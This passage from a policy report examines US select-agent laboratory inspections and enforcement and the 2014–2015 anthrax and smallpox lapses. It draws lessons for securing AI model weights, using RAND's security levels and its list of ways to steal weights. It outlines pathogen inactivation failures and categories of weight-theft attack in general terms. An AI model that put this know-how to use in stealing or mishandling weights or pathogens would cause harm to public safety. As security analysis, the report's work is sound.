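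Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University professor who had testified to Congress about CDC safety lapses, concluded from the documents that the inspectors had missed all 16 deficiencies they could have identified. He blamed faulty checklists and untrained inspectors who had to learn on the job. Thomas Frieden, then CDC's director, had accepted the inspector general's criticism in 2011 and promised new training and an audit of procedures.

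The figure of 16 misses out of 16 is Ebright's own tally from a small group of laboratories inspected more than fifteen years ago, so it is weak evidence of how much CDC inspectors miss today. It does suggest that an agency can inspect for years without knowing its own error rate. An agency could roughly estimate that rate by having a second team re-inspect even a few laboratories each year without seeing the first team's results.

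GAO found in 2017 that the program had not formally assessed which laboratory activities carry the highest risk, so it could not be sure that it was directing inspectors toward them.

### Severity grades and penalties

When HHS OIG did its first study, the program was still drafting a scale to separate trivial observations from grave ones. It finished the scale in September 2017, after GAO had criticized its enforcement as inconsistent. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, in a version archived in 2020, has three grades:

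| Grade | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | An immediate threat to health or security, or a sign that the laboratory needs systemic improvement | An unapproved person has access to an agent; a laboratory with Tier 1 agents lacks its three barriers; the inventory is so inaccurate that nobody can tell whether anything is missing |
| Moderate | A potential threat, likely to affect safety or security if the laboratory does not correct it | An intruder could get through a false ceiling without special tools; the laboratory does not inspect itself |
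| Low | Unlikely to be an immediate threat, but below good practice | The security plan omits shipping and receiving; the laboratory holds no annual drill; the inventory contains copying errors |

Many of the security observations from 2013 to 2015 would probably be graded low on this scale, including most of the 198 on shipping and receiving. The low grade for a missing drill is harder to defend, because it treats failing to test the plan as no more serious than a copying error. A review of AI developers that borrowed the scale would do better to grade a skipped penetration test as at least moderate. Under the program, repeated low-grade faults may count as more serious.

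The program can respond in several ways:

- Increased monitoring. The program follows the corrections closely and may send inspectors back.
- A corrective action plan. The laboratory proposes steps, works to a timetable the program sets and reports its progress. It may decline, but then it has to fix everything within 30 days of receiving the inspection report.
- Immediate action. The program stops part of the work, such as one scientist's experiments or the use of one room, until the laboratory meets set conditions.
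- Suspension. All work with select agents stops, but the laboratory may keep the agents in secure storage. The program also refers every suspended laboratory to outside investigators.
- Revocation. The laboratory loses its registration. The program uses this if a laboratory is unwilling or unable to follow the rules and so endangers health, or if it cannot keep agents secure even in storage.

Suspension stops the work and leaves the dangerous material where it is. An order to halt a training run would do the same, because the developer would still hold its saved checkpoints and have to guard them.

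The program refers cases to the HHS Office of Inspector General or to USDA's investigators rather than imposing fines itself. As of 2017, they could fine an individual up to $250,000 and a laboratory up to $500,000 for each violation. The program refers possible crimes to the FBI, and a conviction can bring up to five years in prison.

Corrections often have to wait for the written inspection report, and for years many reports were late. GAO cited a CDC analysis of reports from 2016, which took between 4 and 224 business days to issue. About 27% missed the 30-day target. Timeliness has since improved. In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final reports in an average of 19 business days, and 88% were on time, despite a lapse in funding that autumn.

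### Seventy actions and no revocations

From 2013 through 2015, CDC took 70 compliance actions against 40 laboratories, about one in seven of those registered with it. Fifty of the actions were referrals to other agencies, 16 were corrective action plans, and four were suspensions. CDC did not deny any applications or revoke any registrations.

Of the four suspended laboratories, one could not show that its procedures would contain its agents, and another had several failings in areas such as training, records and security. The other two had made unauthorized transfers or allowed unauthorized access. All four later got their registrations back.

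These figures, which include no revocations, could mean that CDC was too lenient or that laboratories corrected their faults before CDC needed to do anything harsher. Deciding between these explanations requires other evidence.

The corrective action plans are some evidence that laboratories fix the problems inspectors find. Twelve of the 16 laboratories had completed their plans by December 2016. HHS OIG's 2018 study describes two laboratories with such plans in more detail. One had not inspected itself for three years because its previous Responsible Official had not understood the job, and CDC inspectors made 55 observations there in June 2015. It started a plan that November and completed it 11 months later. The other had 98 observations over three years. It started its plan in December 2014, received an extra unannounced inspection, replaced its Responsible Official and finished in May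 2016.

So both laboratories fixed their faults, but slowly, and both were still registered at the end of 2015. Slow repairs may be tolerable at a laboratory that will hold its agents for decades. But a training run often lasts only weeks or months, so an equally slow AI developer could finish the model before it finished the repairs. This is a good reason to make the most important corrections a condition of starting the run.

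The follow-up visits are less encouraging. CDC inspectors made 1,897 observations on the 130 visits meant to verify earlier corrections. Reinspections over unresolved compliance problems had a median of 13 observations, the same as announced renewal inspections. These numbers should have been lower if correction worked well, though CDC may have sent inspectors back to the worst laboratories, and some of the faults may have been new. A count of how often inspectors cited the same laboratory twice for the same fault would help show whether corrections last. An internal CDC review recommended in 2015 that the program analyze its findings for trends, but officials told GAO two years later that they did not yet have the tools.

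The referrals rarely led to punishment. USDA and the FBI closed all 44 of theirs without further action. HHS OIG had received six and closed five by May 2017. Most referrals may simply have been precautions, since CDC made the 44 because of missing vials or incidents in the use or storage of agents, though leniency is also possible.

GAO's evidence of uneven treatment is stronger. It found that the program had not enforced the rules consistently or by any available criteria. Only one of the ten registrations that the program suspended or revoked from 2003 through 2016 belonged to a federal laboratory, though this is weak evidence by itself because federal laboratories were only about 15% of those registered with CDC. But neither HHS OIG nor USDA had ever fined a federal laboratory. HHS OIG had decided not to, reasoning that the government would only be paying itself and that corrective action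 plans improve compliance more. GAO also found that the program had referred various laboratories to HHS OIG for incomplete inactivation, but had not referred HHS's own laboratories after two such incidents in 2014.

Most laboratories probably corrected ordinary faults without punishment. There is much less evidence that the program dealt firmly and evenly with the worst cases, especially when the offender was part of the government.

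Formal action has since become rarer. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program started one corrective action plan and suspended or revoked no registrations. It referred one laboratory to USDA's investigators and none to HHS OIG. It also notified the FBI of 14 matters, compared with about six referrals a year from CDC alone in the earlier period. Laboratories may have improved, or the program may have become more reluctant to act. The totals are consistent with either explanation.

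The lack of denials is easier to explain, because an applicant that fails its first inspection can fix the faults and wait. In 2024 the program had 15 applications for new registration, 12 of them left over from earlier years, and it approved seven. Some of the delay may have been administrative. But an agency that can withhold a certificate until it is satisfied rarely needs to refuse one outright, and it loses that advantage once the laboratory has the agent.

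### Laboratories that report nothing

Inspectors see a laboratory for a few days a year at most, so the program depends on laboratories to report thefts, losses and releases themselves. From 2013 through 2015, 74 laboratories registered with CDC sent 341 reports of such events, including some near misses. Most concerned releases, such as spills and torn gloves, and none concerned a theft. In one case, a worker caught an infection after culture plates spilled in transit.

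The other 201 laboratories, or 73%, reported no incidents in three years. CDC officials told HHS OIG that this concerned them. They thought these laboratories might pose a greater risk than those that reported incidents. Gloves tear and vials crack in any busy laboratory, so one that reports nothing year after year may be failing to notice such events, may not know that it has to report them, or may be choosing not to report them.

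Some of the laboratories that reported no events must have had none. A laboratory that keeps a few vials in a locked freezer and never opens them has little to report. The median among laboratories that did report was two events in three years, so it would not be surprising if a small, careful laboratory had none. The number of reports means little unless it is compared with the amount of work a laboratory does. HHS OIG noted that CDC had not yet combined each laboratory's incidents, inspection findings and penalties into one picture of its risk.

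Older figures suggest that the number of incident reports depends heavily on laboratories' reporting habits. HHS and USDA told Congress that they received 83 reports of theft, loss or release between February 2003 and the end of 2006, or about 21 a year. From 2013 to 2015, CDC received about 114 a year. The two counts don't cover quite the same laboratories or events, and the amount of work may have grown. Still, many early incidents probably went unreported, since laboratories are unlikely to have become five times as careless. If so, a regulator that judged laboratories by their number of reports would have penalized those that reported honestly.

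Staff can also report problems without going through their employer. The inspectors general at HHS and USDA take confidential reports about select agents from both staff and the public. In 2024 the two offices received one such report in total, so this channel currently does little to make up for underreporting by laboratories.

### Why counting vials cannot rule out theft

Inspectors also look directly for missing material by comparing the inventory with what is in the freezer. For a living agent, the inventory is essentially a list of containers that records where each one came from, where it is stored, and who moved it and when. If a whole vial disappears, a careful count will reveal it.

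The experts GAO consulted pointed out that a thief could take a trace of a pathogen from a vial and grow more elsewhere, and the vial count would still match. Toxins such as ricin do not reproduce. Part 73 requires laboratories to record the initial and current quantity of each toxin, so a thief who takes a useful amount leaves a shortage that someone might measure.

For living agents, records of who had access are more useful than records of what is in the freezer. A log of everyone who enters an area containing select agents can at least narrow down who might have taken a sample. CDC inspectors cited the rule requiring this log more often than any other record-keeping rule, with 162 observations, compared with 100 for the requirement to keep an accurate inventory. The nearest equivalent for model weights is a log of who read or copied the files, and a reviewer would need to know whether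 an administrator could switch it off.

An inventory count can miss the theft of a trace amount, so the lack of any reported theft between 2003 and 2017 is weak evidence that none occurred. USDA and the FBI investigated and closed referrals that included missing vials, and none led to criminal charges. This is slightly reassuring, since it means most missing vials are probably bookkeeping errors. But those investigations began because someone noticed a missing vial, and the theft of only a trace would not have prompted one.

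## The anthrax and smallpox lapses of 2014

Within a few weeks in the summer of 2014, CDC admitted that it might have exposed its own staff to live anthrax, a scientist found smallpox virus in an unlocked storage room near Washington, and CDC's director learned that one of his laboratories had mistakenly shipped a deadly strain of bird flu. Nobody fell ill, and nobody is known to have stolen anything. Investigators then examined these laboratories in far more detail than a three-day inspection allows, so their reports show much of what earlier inspections had caught and missed.

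### How anthrax left containment

The anthrax incident began in a CDC laboratory in Atlanta that helps about 150 others test for biological weapons. According to the internal report that CDC (2014) published that July, staff wanted to test a machine that identifies bacteria by their proteins, which is faster than growing them. They planned to run the samples in lower-containment laboratories that were not approved to handle live anthrax, so they had to inactivate the bacteria first.

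On June 2, the laboratory's supervisor asked another CDC laboratory for advice because it had used the machine on *Brucella*. Its staff treated the bacteria with alcohol, then with strong formic acid for ten minutes, and then added another solvent. To check that the bacteria were dead, they spread a little of the liquid on a plate of nutrient jelly and waited 48 hours. If nothing grew, they took the rest out of containment. The method had worked on the three species of *Brucella* they tested.

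Anthrax bacteria are harder to kill than *Brucella* because they form spores, dormant cells that can survive harsh chemicals. A 2012 paper had already concluded that the formic acid method did not sterilize anthrax, and it described filtering out the spores as well. CDC found that neither the supervisor nor the scientist who did the work knew the literature well enough.

On June 5, the scientist used the borrowed method on eight select agents, including anthrax. A colleague wondered whether filtering would affect the machine's readings, so they filtered half of each extract. They put samples on 16 plates after ten minutes of treatment and checked them 24 hours later, when nothing had grown. The *Brucella* laboratory recommended waiting 48 hours, but the scientist had understood otherwise from a telephone call. The scientist moved the extracts, which had by then spent 24 hours in the chemicals,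 to a lower-containment room and took portions to two other laboratories over the following week.

The scientist also meant to sterilize the plates with pressurized steam in an autoclave and then throw them away. But the autoclave door was hard to open, so the plates went back into the incubator. On June 13, eight days after the experiment, the colleague came to dispose of them and saw bacteria growing on the plate of unfiltered anthrax. CDC acknowledged that if the scientist had sterilized the plates as planned, nobody would have discovered the problem.

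The shortened wait may have made no difference, though it is the most obvious mistake. CDC was not sure that 48 hours would have been enough, since the treatment had damaged the bacteria and traces of the chemicals on the plate could have slowed their growth. The *Brucella* laboratory had never tried its method, or its way of checking the method, on anthrax, so staff who followed both exactly could still have sent out live spores.

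CDC recommended antibiotics for 81 staff, as Frieden told Congress in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*. Later experiments suggested the danger had been very small. When CDC gave 50,000 spores the full 24-hour treatment, only four colonies grew over the next eight days. The treatment killed more than 99.99% of the spores, but that is not enough for material that people will handle as if it were harmless.

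### A safeguard that covered only DNA

CDC mainly blamed the lack of a written experiment plan approved by senior scientists. The scientist was fairly new to the laboratory and had never used this procedure on dangerous pathogens. The supervisor had also asked for dangerous strains in case harmless ones gave different readings, although the machine's manufacturer says the machine cannot distinguish between strains of the same species. A competent reviewer would have had a good chance of catching both mistakes.

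The same laboratory had made a similar error in 2006. It sent anthrax DNA to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and a private laboratory, believing the bacteria were dead, but Livermore found live bacteria. In response, the CDC laboratory added checks on DNA samples and required the lead scientist's signature before any left. In 2014 its staff were extracting proteins, so they did not apply the DNA rules. The scientist knew that anthrax DNA had to be filtered before leaving containment but assumed that proteins did not, because the *Brucella* method had no filtering step.

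The laboratory had fixed only the procedure that failed in 2006, not the underlying problem, which was that it had no reliable way to show that any "killed" material was dead. CDC told congressional staff that the scientists in the 2014 incident had not worked there in 2006 and did not know what had happened, according to a memorandum for the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Hearing on "Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident"* (2014).

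In 2006, another CDC laboratory shipped live botulism bacteria that it also believed were dead. In a 2010 audit, the HHS inspector general found that CDC's biosafety plan did not require scientists to test that they had inactivated an agent before transferring it. By 2014, the bioterrorism laboratory still had no procedure for such testing, except for DNA.

### What USDA inspectors found in the same laboratories

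USDA inspectors have led inspections of CDC's own laboratories since October 2012, because CDC would otherwise be inspecting itself. In *Testimony of Dr. Jere Dick* (2014), a senior USDA official told Congress that a team of five had inspected the laboratories in the anthrax incident from June 23 to July 3. They agreed with CDC about the faulty inactivation. They also found problems that CDC's report did not mention, which the House Energy and Commerce Committee memorandum lists:

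- Staff had stored anthrax in unlocked refrigerators in a hallway that people freely walked through. The key to one refrigerator was in its lock.
- Containers of anthrax were missing, and the inspectors had to track them down.
- Some anthrax was still in an unlocked laboratory that was not registered for select agents.
- Nobody had recorded what material went back to registered rooms after the discovery, or how much.

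Much of this anthrax was probably the extracts that staff had believed to be dead. That would explain why staff stored the extracts in ordinary refrigerators, but not why the refrigerators were still unlocked when the inspectors arrived ten days after the discovery. Dick also reported that, until at least June 17, people without approval could enter rooms that contained anthrax or might have been contaminated. The safety failure had become a security failure too. For several days, a thief could have taken possibly live anthrax from a corridor, and the missing paperwork would have made the theft hard to prove.

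CDC's report described "piggybacking", in which staff follow a colleague through a secure door without swiping their own cards. This made it harder to work out who had been exposed. But the report left out the refrigerators and the missing containers. CDC's spokesman explained that USDA's findings had arrived on the day CDC was preparing its report for release, according to the Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. inspectors find further anthrax violations, mishandling*. This only partly explains the omission, because the inspectors had briefed CDC officials on the deficiencies on July 2, nine days before the report came out.

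The difference may be due more to method than to candor. CDC's team interviewed scientists and reviewed documents to find out how the anthrax had got out. The USDA team checked the laboratories against the regulations, which required inspecting the hallway. A developer's own report on a security incident, even an honest one, is likely to have the same limitation as CDC's.

### What earlier inspections had found

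These were not neglected laboratories. CDC inspectors had visited high-containment laboratories on the Atlanta campus nine times since 2005, four of those times with USDA. USDA inspectors had then led ten or eleven inspections of CDC laboratories in less than two years. The HHS inspector general had audited them too. The memorandum for the House Energy and Commerce Committee summarizes what the main reviews found:

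| Date | Reviewer | Findings at CDC |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | HHS inspector general, three reports | Laboratories did not always secure pathogens, restrict access to them, protect transfers or train staff |
| 2011 | HHS inspector general, review of federal laboratories | A scientist had found two vials of select agents in a drawer in an unregistered area; one laboratory let 88 of 168 approved people in before they had biosafety and security training |
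| 2012 | Team led by Canada's public health agency | A favorable report, which CDC cited in its defense |
| March 2014 | USDA inspectors | Inaccurate or incomplete inventories, including for anthrax; no plan for decontaminating a whole laboratory; an autoclave out of order |

In the 2011 review, the inspector general also concluded that CDC inspectors had failed to identify violations. Those failures were therefore part of the problem in Atlanta, but by 2014 CDC had known for years about weak inventories and poor control of access.

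The March 2014 inspection included the bioterrorism laboratory, less than three months before the anthrax experiment. All three findings in the table mattered in June, when inspectors had to search for missing containers, staff used expired disinfectant and disagreed about how to clean up, and an autoclave door jammed. It is not clear whether this autoclave was the one in the March finding. The inspectors had correctly identified weaknesses that would make an accident worse, but they could not have seen the experiment that caused it, because nobody had thought of it yet.

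The inspectors could have noticed in March that the laboratory had no general procedure for proving that material was dead before it left containment. The inspector general had described a similar gap in 2010. The memorandum does not mention the gap among the concerns from March, though its list may be incomplete.

The bird flu incident had some of the same causes. In March 2014, a CDC influenza laboratory shipped a fairly mild virus to a USDA poultry laboratory without realizing that the sample also contained H5N1, a far deadlier strain. The USDA laboratory discovered this in May. The CDC laboratory confirmed it within days but did not tell its management, and Frieden found out only on July 9. CDC (2014) concluded that a scientist had probably not followed good practice and that the team had no approved protocol for the work. Frieden conceded to Congress that CDC had corrected individual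 errors without effectively addressing the broader pattern.

CDC's safety practices proved hard to change quickly. In July 2014, the agency stopped all transfers from its high-containment laboratories pending a review of each laboratory. In December, it mistakenly moved possibly live Ebola virus to a lower-containment laboratory.

### Smallpox in a cardboard box

On July 1, 2014, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) researcher clearing out a cold room before a move found 12 cardboard boxes holding 327 glass vials. The room was in Building 29A, which FDA had occupied since 1972, on the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland. Six of the vials were labeled "variola", the smallpox virus, or "alastrim", its milder form. CDC (2014), which investigated jointly with the FBI, confirmed that all six contained smallpox virus and that the virus in at least two was still alive. The dates on the labels ran from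 1946 to 1964.

An international agreement allows only two places to keep smallpox virus, one at CDC and one in Russia. This cold room had none of the extra security that the select agent rules require for the virus. As far as anyone could remember, nobody had ever locked the room, and it had no entry log or inventory. The numbering on the boxes led the investigators to think that at least two more might be unaccounted for.

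The researcher told House committee staff that he had worked in the room every day and had first seen the boxes in 1992, but had not opened them until July 1, 2014. Several scientists shared the room, and nobody was responsible for everything in it.

NIH had to declare its select agents to the government in 2002 and register them in 2003. The 2002 form listed smallpox virus by name, but NIH did not declare any. It had no record of the vials, and nobody searched the shared rooms. FDA (2016) found that it had not made a complete inventory of its laboratories either then or in 1980, when smallpox was declared eradicated and governments were collecting the remaining virus.

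#### Three chances to find the vials

NIH safety inspectors visited this same cold room in 2011. Their checklist asked whether it contained cardboard, because damp cardboard grows mold. Two inspectors noted that it did, and one told the laboratory to remove all of it. In 2012, inspectors recorded that there was no cardboard in the room, although the boxes were presumably still on the shelf. NIH later said that the rule was aimed at wet or abandoned cardboard, but other staff disputed this. A panel that NIH appointed in 2016 concluded that the policy had been unclear (Bernard, *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel*). The inspectors were looking for mold, so they had no reason to open the boxes.

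Another chance came in 2011, when a CDC inspector preparing to visit an NIH laboratory in Montana read its scientific publications and noticed that a researcher seemed to have experimented with antibiotic-resistant plague. The researcher had received the bacteria in 2007 without the required approval. NIH retrained its select agent scientists, and during the training two of them admitted to having unregistered anthrax. NIH then searched the laboratories known to work with anthrax and found more in three unregistered places, including an FDA freezer in Building 29A.

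By 2012, NIH had found an unregistered select agent in the same building as the smallpox. But it was searching for anthrax, in the laboratories of people known to use it. It also had every lead scientist on the campus sign a statement that they had checked their space for select agents and found none. The FDA scientist who worked in the cold room told House staff that he had checked only his own materials. He probably signed honestly, but NIH could have collected many more such statements without finding a box that belonged to nobody.

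NIH also had earlier evidence that labels could be wrong. Around 2003, one of its laboratories registered some sealed envelopes of plague and other bacteria based on their labels. NIH registered them again in 2007, still unopened. When staff opened them in 2008 to prepare for an audit, one envelope contained seven more vials than its label listed.

#### After the discovery

The response was careless at first. The researcher found the first vial at about 12:30 p.m., and the NIH official in charge of select agents heard about it five hours later. An FDA manager then put the boxes inside a larger cardboard box and carried it by hand to another building, hearing the vials clink on the way. One vial turned out to be broken, though it did not contain smallpox. The investigators said that if a smallpox vial had broken, nothing would have contained the virus.

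CDC destroyed the smallpox in February 2015 while World Health Organization officials watched. Nobody has established who put the vials in the room, according to CIDRAP's *Panel's smallpox sample probe yields policy recommendations, lingering questions*. More than two years passed before FDA finished its own review and NIH appointed its panel. Officials at both agencies told House staff that they had waited partly because the HHS inspector general's investigation was still open. The inspector general eventually closed without a fine all four of its cases about select agents at NIH, including one from 2011.

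### Searching 40 million samples

In August 2014, the White House urged every federal agency that handled infectious agents or toxins to search its laboratories. The U.S. government's *Biosafety and Biosecurity in the United States* (2014) gives the results. Agencies searched more than 4,000 facilities and reviewed the inventories and documents for more than 40 million samples. They reported 38 discoveries, but 11 turned out not to be regulated material, leaving 27 cases of unregistered select agents, not counting the smallpox.

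CDC was responsible for eight of these and USDA for ten, so the two agencies that run the Federal Select Agent Program accounted for two-thirds of the cases. They may have larger collections than other agencies or have searched harder, but knowing the rules had evidently not been enough to prevent these cases. CDC's *Next Steps* reports that its staff searched about 1,000 rooms and over 8 million samples and found 100 misplaced vials, some containing anthrax or plague.

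The government said all this material was in secure laboratory space, so these cases were less alarming than the discovery in the unlocked cold room. Much of the material had belonged to people who had since left, and nobody had taken it over. Some labels used obsolete names for the pathogens, so searching the records for the modern names would have missed that material.

The 27 cases found among 40 million samples are a minimum, because the agencies searched their own laboratories and nobody checked them independently. The agencies also relied heavily on labels and records, since testing 40 million samples was impractical. The search was voluntary outside the federal government, where only 13 organizations reported finding anything, and we do not know how many others looked.

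### The Army's live anthrax

The Defense Department reported no unregistered select agents in the 2014 search. In May 2015, a commercial laboratory in Maryland tested a sample of supposedly dead anthrax from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, and found it alive. Such shipments had been going on for 12 years. The U.S. Army reported that CDC, with help from the Defense Department, traced samples from 17 batches to 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. More than half of the batches still in Dugway's inventory tested positive for live anthrax, according to U.S. Forces Korea's *Work Vows DoD's Live Anthrax Incident 'Will Never Happen Again'* (2015).

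Dugway was therefore holding live anthrax when the Defense Department searched its laboratories, and the search did not find it. The agencies were looking for select agents in the wrong place, because a vial labeled as inactivated anthrax was assumed to no longer be a select agent, and the rules seemed to allow it almost anywhere.

The Defense Department made killed anthrax to develop ways of protecting soldiers and the public, as Hassell (2015) explained in *Shipment of Inactivated Bacillus anthracis (Anthrax)*. Dugway killed the spores with gamma rays and then tested part of each batch for growth. A Pentagon review concluded that staff appeared to have followed their protocols correctly. But the protocols were deficient in the radiation dose, the test for surviving spores and the precautions against contamination, Inside Defense reported.

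The test for surviving spores mattered most because it should have caught any failure of the radiation. According to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*, the crucial mistake was failing to detect live spores after irradiation. Testing a small sample can easily miss them. Suppose ten live spores are spread at random through a batch and the laboratory tests one-twentieth of it. Each spore has a 95% chance of being outside the tested portion, so the chance of missing all ten and passing the batch is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. Damaged spores can also be slow to grow, as they were in Atlanta.

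The data behind the method were also inadequate. At a hearing on the shipments, published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2016), the subcommittee's chairman quoted the Pentagon's admission that its laboratories "routinely operate outside validated experimental data". He understood this to mean that they had been irradiating more spores at a time than their experiments covered. A dose that reliably kills a small number of spores may leave a few alive among a very large number.

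The problem extended beyond CDC but took a different form at Dugway. In Atlanta, a new scientist improvised because there was no approved procedure, whereas experienced staff at Dugway spent years following a procedure that did not work. Every batch that passed the faulty test would have given them more confidence in it. Management made this worse, as the Army's investigators found that a former head of Dugway had "minimized the severity of incidents" that should have led to improvements, according to PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax*. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) found that the Defense Department had made progress on the investigation's 35 recommendations.

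### The 2017 rule on inactivation

Before 2017, a laboratory could largely decide for itself when a select agent was dead. This mattered because the regulations do not cover dead material. A laboratory can store it in an ordinary refrigerator, give it to people who have not had FBI checks and mail it to unregistered laboratories.

Under the Part 73 rule that took effect in 2017, a laboratory can treat an agent as dead only after using a validated procedure and confirming the result with a test for survivors. Before using the procedure, the laboratory must show in-house, with its own data, that it works. It may use a substitute strain for this validation only if that strain is known to be equally hard to kill, and if some strains are tougher than others, it must test the tougher ones.

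To keep the procedure reliable, the Responsible Official must review it every year, after any failure, and whenever the procedure or the lead scientist changes. If a validated procedure fails, the Responsible Official must investigate, and must tell CDC or USDA if the cause is unclear. The lead scientist's signed certificate must accompany any material sent to someone else, so the recipient knows who vouches for it and which method they used.

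In Atlanta, this rule would have required staff to try the formic acid method on anthrax before relying on it. Going by CDC's later experiment, they would probably have found survivors. The rule would have helped less at Dugway, where staff already had a written procedure, some data and a test. Someone would still have had to notice that the data covered fewer spores than the laboratory was treating and that the test could miss survivors. The rule gives inspectors a file to check, but they must understand the science to check it properly.

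A developer may similarly decide that some version of a model's weights, such as an early checkpoint or a smaller copy, is not sensitive enough to need full protection, and then give more people access to it. A reviewer should ask who makes that decision and on what evidence, because every other control depends on it.

### Which failures an inspection beforehand could catch

Four different things went wrong in these incidents, and an inspection before work starts is much better at catching some of them than others.

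The Atlanta laboratory changed its procedure without review, going from asking for advice to doing the experiment in three days. Inspectors could have caught that change only if they had happened to be there, but they could have checked whether the laboratory had a working system for approving new procedures. For example, they could have picked a few recent experiments and asked to see the approved plan for each. If the staff can't produce one, they will probably skip approval next time too. This check does not guarantee that reviewers will spot a mistake like the one with the spores, or that staff will recognize a change as important enough to need approval.

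CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, an internal review that Frieden ordered in 2015, found that select agent laboratories had no standard process for identifying their riskiest activities. Without one, staff and inspectors cannot easily tell which changes deserve attention. The same would be true at an AI developer, where engineers may change storage systems or permissions several times during a training run.

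An advance inspection could have done the most good by catching the unvalidated safeguard. The weakness was visible on paper long before the accident, and an inspector could have found it by asking for data showing that the method killed anthrax spores in the quantities the lab used. The Atlanta lab had no such data, and Dugway's data did not match its practice. Dugway's registration would have come up for renewal several times over the 12 years of shipments, so inspectors had opportunities to ask. The faulty method stayed in use for so long, which suggests that they either did not ask or accepted a poor answer.

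A reviewer of security for model weights can likewise ask for evidence that a control works, not just that it exists. If a developer relies on an alarm that detects large data transfers, the reviewer can ask when someone last tried to set it off and how large the transfer was.

In some of the lapses, staff departed from the plan. They left a key in the refrigerator door, followed each other through secure doors and entered before they had finished their training. An inspection before a laboratory receives its first agent can't catch any of this, since there is no practice to observe yet. An inspection of an operating laboratory can catch some of it. Training records revealed the 88 untrained people, and the March 2014 inspection found the bad inventories. Unannounced visits, or continuous records that staff cannot easily alter, are better at catching habits such as leaving a key in a lock.

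Reviewers had reported poor access control and poor inventories at CDC since at least 2008, and USDA inspectors found both again in 2014. An advance inspection would therefore have prevented little here unless someone had the power to stop the work until CDC fixed the problems. USDA did order the two laboratories involved to stop select agent work, but only after the accident.

An ordinary inspection starts from the register, so it is poorly suited to finding material that nobody listed. Inspectors could have visited NIH's registered rooms every month without finding the smallpox. Unlisted material turned up through a physical clear-out of the building, a search of every room regardless of who owned its contents, a retraining session that led people to own up, and an inspector who read the scientists' publications. All of these can be done before work starts, though a full search is expensive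 and has to include places where nobody expects to find anything.

This should be somewhat easier with model weights, because software can scan a storage system for very large files much faster than people can open freezers. But it scans only the systems someone points it at. A checkpoint on a former employee's account or with an outside cloud provider could be missed the way the boxes in Building 29A were, because everyone who comes across it assumes it belongs to somebody else.

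## What AI developers say about weight security and what checks have shown

CDC inspectors judge a laboratory against Part 73 and a detailed biosafety manual. The closest equivalent for model weights is a less settled scale that RAND proposed in 2024. It runs from SL1, which is enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the most capable states.

### RAND's five levels

The security a system needs depends on who is likely to attack it. RAND therefore sorted attacks into five classes by the money, skill and staff behind them, and defined each security level as the protection needed against one class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND worked out the details with help from 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at leading AI companies.

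| Level | Attackers the system should probably stop | Some of the measures RAND lists | Testing RAND expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers with no particular target | Limits on access to the weights; a log of who used it | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; monitoring of every copy on the network | Outside reviews; payments to people who report flaws |
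| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, dishonest employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defense | Constant penetration tests, including of the buildings; an elite outside team that can see the design and code |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers of defense | Repeated attempts to extract the weights, by people and by automated tools |
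| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight layers of defense | A search for flaws that nobody has yet discovered |

SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer could meet SL2 and still have little to stop an engineer with access from copying the weights. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the highest level, because some of the equipment did not exist and developers would probably need help from national security agencies.

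The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but split on the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, while others considered restricting access that much unnecessary or unworkable. A reviewer who holds a developer to SL4 therefore relies on disputed judgments much more than a CDC inspector who checks for three barriers does.

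A developer that says it meets SL3 could mean that its system can probably stop syndicates and dishonest employees, which is how RAND defines the level. It could instead mean that it has implemented the measures in RAND's SL3 benchmark, which the experts considered the minimum. A developer could implement all of these measures and still lose the weights, much as Dugway's staff followed their written procedure and shipped live anthrax. RAND warned that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and that deciding which real systems meet them is difficult and even controversial.

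### Thirty-eight ways to steal weights

RAND also listed 38 kinds of attack that could help a thief reach the weights. Attackers had already used most of them against other targets. Twenty are attacks on software, passwords, access systems or the AI model itself. The other 18 involve tapping networks and equipment, getting into buildings, compromising suppliers, or bribing, blackmailing or planting staff. A review that looked only at computer settings would miss nearly half the list.

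Eight of the 38 kinds of attack are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A developer therefore has to decide early whether to try to stop states, since that changes how it builds its data centers and whom it hires. Strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. If a team keeps a spare copy of the weights on a less secure server, a thief can steal that copy without getting past the defenses around the main one.

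In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the scale to the techniques and design know-how behind AI models, and identified 44 ways to steal those. They call the 2024 levels WSL1 to WSL5 (W for "weight") to distinguish them from the new ones. A developer might reasonably aim for the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its know-how.

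Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it exists in conversations, documents and people's memories, while weights are files that a company can gather in one place and monitor. The experts the researchers consulted thought that attacks through people, including those that exploit careless talk by employees, were highly feasible for every class of attacker.

### What the companies have promised

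In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the White House to invest in protecting unreleased model weights from outside attackers and insiders. Several developers also published frameworks that tie security to what a model can do, with stronger protection for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example. RAND reviewed the frameworks in 2024 and found that they did not yet contain concrete security plans.

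By 2025 they had become more specific, though each company went about it differently:

- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended a RAND level for each dangerous capability it tracked, starting at about SL2.
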